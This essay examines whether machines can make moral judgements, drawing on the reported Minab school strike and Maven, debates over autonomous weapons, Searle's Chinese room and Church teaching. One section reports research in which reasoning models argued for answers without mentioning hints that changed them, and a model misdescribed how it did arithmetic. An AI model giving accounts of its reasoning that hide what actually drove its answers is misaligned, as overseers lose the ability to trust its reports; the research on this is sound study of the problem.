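On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children. The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes as lawful targets.

The school stood on land that had once been part of the military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had been added years before the attack, but US databases still listed the site as military. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

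Accounts of the software's role have changed over time. Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed people. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list analysts had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. They said the military was then using AI mainly for unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that a machine would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a search of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school.

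Later reports said that some people had known of the problem. A letter on the website of the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) says that an analyst raised concerns as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) adds that alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, which would mean that people overrode a useful warning from software.

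In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing officials familiar with the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. According to Chennamkulath's summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the officials described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, too little time and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision.

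The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently and commanders decide on strikes. These accounts can be reconciled. If Maven relied on a database that listed the school as a naval facility, it could have recommended the school without misclassifying any images. A commander could then have approved the recommendation because it matched the official record. It is unclear how closely anyone checked, because the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. Lawmakers say Central Command had held on to the report since receiving a first version in April (Egypt Independent, 2026).

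A UN fact-finding mission has produced the nearest thing to an official public finding. It concluded that the United States probably carried out the strike and failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission considered the strike an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction would require, and US officials didn't respond to the mission's requests for information. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike.

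The reported failure was in distinction and the duty to verify. Nobody has suggested that a commander knew about the children and judged their deaths proportionate. If a site is recorded as a naval base with no civilians, the expected number of civilian deaths is zero, and the strike is allowed at any value of *k*. Even a machine with perfect moral judgement would have approved it, unless it doubted the record.

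After the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. These changes concern matters of fact, where there is good reason to expect software to help.

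### Could machines comply better than soldiers?

Arkin argued that robots, though not perfect, might eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, and that if so we should want to use them. A robot can wait to be shot at before it fires, because it has no life to protect. It doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend. He cited a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating them. Arkin has nevertheless supported a moratorium on such weapons until they meet the standard he set.

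The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes further, arguing in a 2016 article that the values behind the rule of law require us to automate law as far as possible, including the law that soldiers apply in battle. A law should treat like cases alike, and a machine need not share the biases of the person who would otherwise apply it. He also thinks sending out a competent robot is not very different from sending out a soldier or a judge, because in each case we give authority to an agent we don't then directly control.

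Both arguments hold only if the machine is competent. They are strongest for abuses such as revenge killings, where the law is clear and people break it anyway. They are weaker for proportionality, because applying a limit consistently, as a machine can, doesn't make the limit right if no one agrees on what it should be.

Success in one narrow task does not show that whole campaigns become safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased after the AI was introduced. The software may not have caused the increase, because President Trump also relaxed the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began. Still, anyone who claims that AI makes war more humane should be able to cite a campaign in which it did.

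### The case for human judgement

Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim point that will do the least harm to civilians, and he accepts that software can help with it. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, given the harm that will remain. He argues that this balance has no objective measure and requires human judgement.

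In the rocket store example, the table solves the easy problem, and the hard one is *k*. Sharkey is right that no instrument can measure *k*, but officers don't have one either, and in Statman's experiment their answers didn't converge. The lack of a measure therefore can't by itself show that people get the answer right and machines get it wrong. It could still be a reason to want a person to decide, if we think someone should have to answer for a choice that can't be settled by calculation.

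The ICRC bases its argument partly on the wording of Article 57, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It holds that these are human beings, who can't transfer their legal duties to a machine. Some military lawyers reply that the article prescribes an analysis, which a weapon might one day do as well as a person, or better. The two views are partly compatible, because a commander can be legally responsible for an attack and still rely on a machine's estimate, as she relies on a map. They conflict when she launches a weapon without knowing which target it will choose.

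The ICRC's point about circumstances is harder to answer. Suppose a commander judges the risk to a few farmers proportionate and, at eight in the morning, releases an autonomous weapon to destroy any tank it finds in a valley. By noon the tank crews have surrendered and refugees have filled the road. Her judgement no longer fits the situation, and the weapon would have to detect the change and make the judgement again. The ICRC has therefore recommended limits on how long such weapons may operate, over what area and against what kinds of target. In 2021 it also called for a ban on those that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

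The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that moral judgement depends on people engaging with the particular situation they face, and that targeting software trains its users to see that situation as a stream of data to process quickly. They may keep the formal power to refuse a target but lose the time and the habit needed to use it. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article of "short-circuiting critical human review". Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) also argues that the technology doesn't lessen the need for human judgement.

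If the reports about Minab are accurate, they support Schwarz's concern, because the people in the process didn't stop the strike. They also suggest that adding a person isn't enough. An officer who has one minute to approve a recommendation, and no information except what the system provides, can exercise little judgement. To exercise more, she would need time, an independent source of information, and superiors who don't punish her for refusing.

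### The UN talks and US policy

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but countries can still disagree about what each context requires.

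The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution, but such resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against the next one. In *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a post on its law and policy blog dated 3 December 2026, the ICRC was still urging states to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

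A Pentagon directive of January 2023 says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but US policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a decision to launch the weapon may be enough. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them.

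The directive covers weapons, so less of it applies to a system like Maven, which recommends targets to people. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that does grave harm to civilians.

Oversight has also grown more slowly than use. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office in charge of the responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, when the war began. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by September.

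## Right verdicts and right reasons

Suppose a machine always gave the verdict that the best human judges would give, whether about Maria's promise, a painting or an air strike. Many philosophers would still say that it wasn't really judging, or that we shouldn't let it decide.

Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges children, but only because a reputation for cheating would lose him customers. He does the right thing, but the right reason for doing it would be that the price is fair. His motive makes him unreliable, since he might well cheat a tourist who would never find out. The imaginary machine doesn't have that weakness, because its verdicts match those of good judges in every case. If its lack of good reasons is a fault, that can't be because it risks bad verdicts.

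### Two soldiers

Besides arguing that morality can't be codified, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued against autonomous weapons by describing two soldiers who never break the rules. Both fight for a country that is defending itself against invasion. One is a racist who enlists because the war lets him kill members of the invaders' ethnic group, as he has always longed to do. The other is a sociopath (his description is quoted in Dombrovszki, 2021, *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*). He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never treats harm to others as a reason against an act. Perhaps he enlists because he loves following orders. Each man kills scores of enemy soldiers while respecting distinction and proportionality.

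Purves and colleagues expect us to object to sending either man, and they think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill, but it cannot act for reasons at all.
3. So it is wrong in one respect to let it decide, even if every target is lawful.

The first premise extends an old rule of just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how states may fight. The rule requires a state to go to war with the right intention. A government that found a pretext to invade its neighbour and seize its gold mines would violate it. Dombrovszki notes that the traditional theory doesn't apply the rule to everything a soldier does on the battlefield, though Purves and colleagues cite other philosophers who do.

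Armies already recruit some sociopaths by accident. Purves and colleagues reply that foreseeing this is different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to war, which they compare to deploying autonomous weapons.

Some of the comparison's force may come from facts about people. We expect a man who is indifferent to suffering to do something terrible sooner or later, and we find it hard to set that expectation aside even when the example requires us to. The racist also despises the people he kills, which a machine without attitudes can't do.

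The argument also has an odd consequence for landmines, which Purves and colleagues accept. A mine that could distinguish soldiers from children would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine isn't, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They add that we must weigh this objection against the civilians the mine would spare. Few people would hesitate to replace ordinary mines with ones that could make this distinction, which suggests that the objection is not very strong.

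Dombrovszki objects that most people welcome driverless cars, which may also have to make life-and-death decisions, for instance when a crash is unavoidable. One could answer that a car seldom faces such a choice, while an autonomous weapon is designed to make it. That makes the objection to letting machines make such decisions much weaker for cars, but doesn't remove it.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, later tried to explain how an autonomous weapon wrongs the soldier it kills. On their view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other agents who can understand the value of a human life. A machine can't understand this, so an army that sends one breaks the terms on which soldiers fight. It is doubtful whether soldiers accept any such terms. A conscript might well prefer to face a machine that reliably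 noticed when he was surrendering, rather than a human who could appreciate the value of his life but was too frightened to notice.

### Twenty per cent and five per cent

On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often mistaken about what is in front of him. The soldier chooses a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine that can't use moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. If each chose 1,000 targets, the soldier would attack 150 more wrong targets than the machine. Anyone who still prefers the soldier has to think that 1,000 choices made without moral reasons are worse than those 150 extra attacks.

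Purves and colleagues don't claim that. They think fewer mistakes could outweigh this reason, like the one from codifiability, though it never goes away. They also hold, in Danaher's summary, that a machine without moral reasons keeps making moral mistakes even when it conforms better to what morality requires. But "mistake" is a strange word for hitting the right target. If they mean only that nobody deserves moral credit for the choice, they may be correct, but whether people near the target are harmed matters more to them than who gets credit.

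In this case, we assume that someone has measured both error rates and that the rates will hold in the next battle. Real commanders wouldn't know this, and a soldier who cares about civilians has a motive to look again when something seems odd. So in practice there are good grounds for valuing right reasons, but those grounds concern reliability and would disappear if the machine really were more reliable.

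### What it takes to act for a reason

Purves and colleagues consider several accounts of acting for a reason. On one, Maria stops for the stranger for a reason if she wants to help him and believes that stopping will help. On another, she must regard his need as counting in favour of stopping. On a third, his need must strike her in a certain way, so that she finds herself thinking about it. They say a machine can do none of these things.

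A chess program makes this less obvious. We say it moved its queen because a bishop threatened it, and this is a good explanation, since the program wouldn't have moved the queen if the bishop hadn't been there. If a belief is just a state that tracks how things are, and a desire is just a state that steers behaviour towards a result, then the program has very simple versions of both. But if beliefs and desires require consciousness, it probably has neither.

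AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the point where thought becomes practical. Someone who sincerely judges that lying is wrong is usually at least a little reluctant to lie. If a language model printed "lying is wrong" and then lied to a customer in its next task, we might reasonably doubt that it had made a moral judgement. A tester can check for such mismatches by comparing what a model condemns with what it does.

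The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds another practical ability, interpreting blame correctly and responding to it appropriately. Engineers have reason to build this ability into robots that must tell combatants from non-combatants, because those robots will sometimes get it wrong and people will blame them. A robot with this ability would differ usefully from the sociopath, though it might still not care that it had killed someone.

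### Searle's room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program. He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, which he couldn't read. People outside would pass in questions in Chinese, and he would follow the rules to send back answers that a native speaker might have written. He would understand neither the questions nor the answers, and he argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more.

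The questions in Searle's Chinese room could be moral ones. Someone asks in Chinese whether Maria may break her promise, and Searle copies out the characters for "she may". The verdict may be right, but he doesn't know that it concerns a promise, or that he has given a verdict. Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet, and on his view simulating judgement doesn't produce judgement either.

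Functionalists disagree. They hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it and what it causes, not because of what it is made of. Similarly, anything that does the job of catching mice is a mousetrap. Functionalists can accept that a simulated storm gets nothing wet and still point out that a simulated addition gives a real sum. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a simulated judgement is a real judgement, as with addition, or only a model of one, as with a storm.

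They also reply that Searle is only one part of the system in the room, and that a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron in the speaker's head does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors and still understand nothing. His opponents can say that his head would then contain a second process, which understood Chinese although he didn't. That sounds far-fetched, but so does memorising a rulebook big enough to answer every question.

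In another argument for functionalism, surgeons replace Maria's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes, and she still explains why promises matter. It would be strange if a single chip made her understanding vanish, and almost as strange if it faded without her noticing. Searle could accept that it fades. Her behaviour would be the same either way, so his position is hard to disprove and also hard to support.

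Searle accepted that machines can think. He regarded the brain as a machine, and allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers could understand. He also gave no reason to expect worse verdicts from a program, because he stipulated that the answers in his example are as good as a person's. Someone who accepts everything he wrote about the room can still believe that a brain simulation would reach all of Maria's verdicts.

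### Beauty at first hand

The corresponding view about taste is that a judgement of beauty has to come from one's own experience of the object. For Kant, I make a judgement of taste when I look at a rose and call it beautiful because of the pleasure I take in it. If I compare many such judgements and conclude that roses in general are beautiful, I am only generalising from judgements of taste. A program trained on people's ratings does the same even when it rates a single rose, since it only predicts their taste.

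The British philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the idea its modern name, the acquaintance principle. According to the principle, judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects, and people can pass them on to one another only within narrow limits. If a friend says that the barn painting is beautifully balanced, I can report that opinion, but it would be odd to say "it's beautifully balanced" as my own verdict before I had seen the painting.

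Some cases challenge the principle. None of the paintings of Apelles, the most famous painter of ancient Greece, survives, but it is reasonable to believe on the word of ancient writers that some were beautiful. A defender can reply that believing a painting to be beautiful is different from judging it beautiful. This reply saves the principle but makes it less of an obstacle to machines, which could then have well-founded beliefs about beauty even if they never made an aesthetic judgement.

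A program that receives every pixel of a picture, unlike someone who has only read a review, has more information about the colours than any viewer could take in. If it lacks acquaintance with the picture, it must be because it has no experience of what it processes. A wine merchant who has lost her sense of smell might still use the grape, the vintage and a chemical analysis to recommend bottles that her customers love. We would trust her advice, but if she held up a glass and called it delicious, we would think she was remembering or guessing.

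Wollheim thought that moral judgements differ from aesthetic ones here. But something similar seems to be missing when people take moral verdicts on trust. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills described Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong, accepts a reliable friend's word that it is, and thinks no further about it. Eleanor may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Hills thinks understanding includes being able to explain the verdict and to work out what follows in similar cases. Someone who asked a perfect machine about every dilemma would be in Eleanor's position, however well the machine could explain its verdicts.

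### The Catholic position

The Catholic Church has made the best-known official statement that moral judgement exceeds any algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis (2023) wrote that the human capacity for moral judgement is "more than a complex collection of algorithms". He concluded that a machine can't be programmed to reproduce it, and that people must keep meaningful oversight of weapons.

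Francis developed the point in June 2024 in an address to G7 leaders, which the Vatican published in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, whereas human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding", which takes practical wisdom. His example was software that helps judges determine whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It estimates the risk of another crime from categories such as the offence and behaviour in prison, and perhaps ethnic origin or education. Francis said that people develop and can surprise us, and that a machine can't take this into account.

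A program can allow for surprise in one sense, by giving a probability instead of a prediction. If 30 per cent of prisoners with a certain record reoffend, it can report that figure for each of them. The human judge doesn't know which prisoners will change either. Francis's point about fairness is stronger, because a prisoner may deserve to have someone consider what she has done to change, not only how people like her usually behave. He also said, rightly, that algorithms can examine only what someone has put into numerical form, but a photograph or a written account of Maria's morning can be converted to numbers too.

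The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two of its departments, rejects defining intelligence by outputs. It argues that Turing's test covers only particular intellectual tasks, without assessing how the machine produces its responses. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and grows through experiences such as an illness or a reconciliation. It includes the ability to savour what is good and beautiful, a position close to Kant's view of taste.

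According to the note, AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" leaves room for later machines to do better. But the note also states without qualification that a human being, unlike a machine, is a moral agent, who acts freely, takes responsibility and can listen to conscience. Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, returned to the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026).

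Most of this concerns what a judge is, and the Vatican grants that AI can imitate many products of human intelligence. Its reasons are partly theological. If the soul takes part in every decision, the dualist's objection to brain simulation applies. These texts give people who don't believe in such a soul no reason to expect an AI's verdicts to differ from a person's, but they might still agree that only a person can be responsible for those verdicts.

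### Do a model's stated reasons drive its answers?

Experiments can test whether a model acts for a reason in a weak sense, by checking whether the reason it gives made a difference to its verdict. Haas and colleagues asked for this kind of evidence about moral competence. Experiments can't show whether a machine has a soul or understands Chinese.

Suppose a model answers that Maria may stop because the road is empty and the stranger could be in danger. A tester changes the road to a busy one with a garage in sight. If the verdict changes, the danger probably mattered. If it stays the same, the stated reason may have had no effect, or another reason may have been sufficient, such as that a house move can wait. To find out which, the tester also has to make the move urgent.

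In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the models argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

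Another team at Anthropic examined a model's internal steps while it added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. That is a correct way to get 95, but it isn't how the model got it. A model might likewise give an excellent justification for a moral verdict it had reached in some other way.

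The evaluation group METR found later in 2025 that this depends on how hard the task is. When models had to work through several steps to use a hint, their written reasoning almost always revealed that they had used it. That is encouraging for complicated cases, but less so for familiar moral questions, which a model may be able to answer without written reasoning, so any reasoning it does write could be a rationalisation. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but the method works on any model.

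People do this too. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues asked 160 volunteers how far they agreed with moral statements, then used a trick clipboard to reverse the meaning of two of them. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* goes further, describing the justifications people give under pressure as after-the-fact rationalisations, and asks why we should demand more of robots. Arkin does demand more, and objects to neural networks in weapons because they can't reconstruct a justification for their choices.

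People confabulate too, but that is a poor reason to relax the standard for machines that advise or act for millions of people. We can also run a model on the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which we can't do with a judge, so we should be able to learn more about a model's real reasons than about a judge's.

### What people will accept

Most people don't want machines to make moral decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred a human decision-maker, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. The aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. It weakened in some conditions, such as when the machine only advised a person, but was hard to eliminate.

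The participants seem to share the intuition behind the example of the sociopathic soldier, which is evidence that the intuition is common, though common intuitions about minds can be wrong. The finding also matters for policy, since a hospital may have good reason not to use a machine if its patients refuse to accept the machine's decisions.

The participants' objection to machines making moral decisions has no bearing on whether moral judgement is computable, because people's feelings about machine judges don't change which verdicts an algorithm gives. The participants weren't rejecting the verdicts themselves either, since they objected even to decisions with good results. To find out whether people accept a machine's verdicts, researchers have to hide where the verdicts came from, as they did when readers compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of philosophy students.
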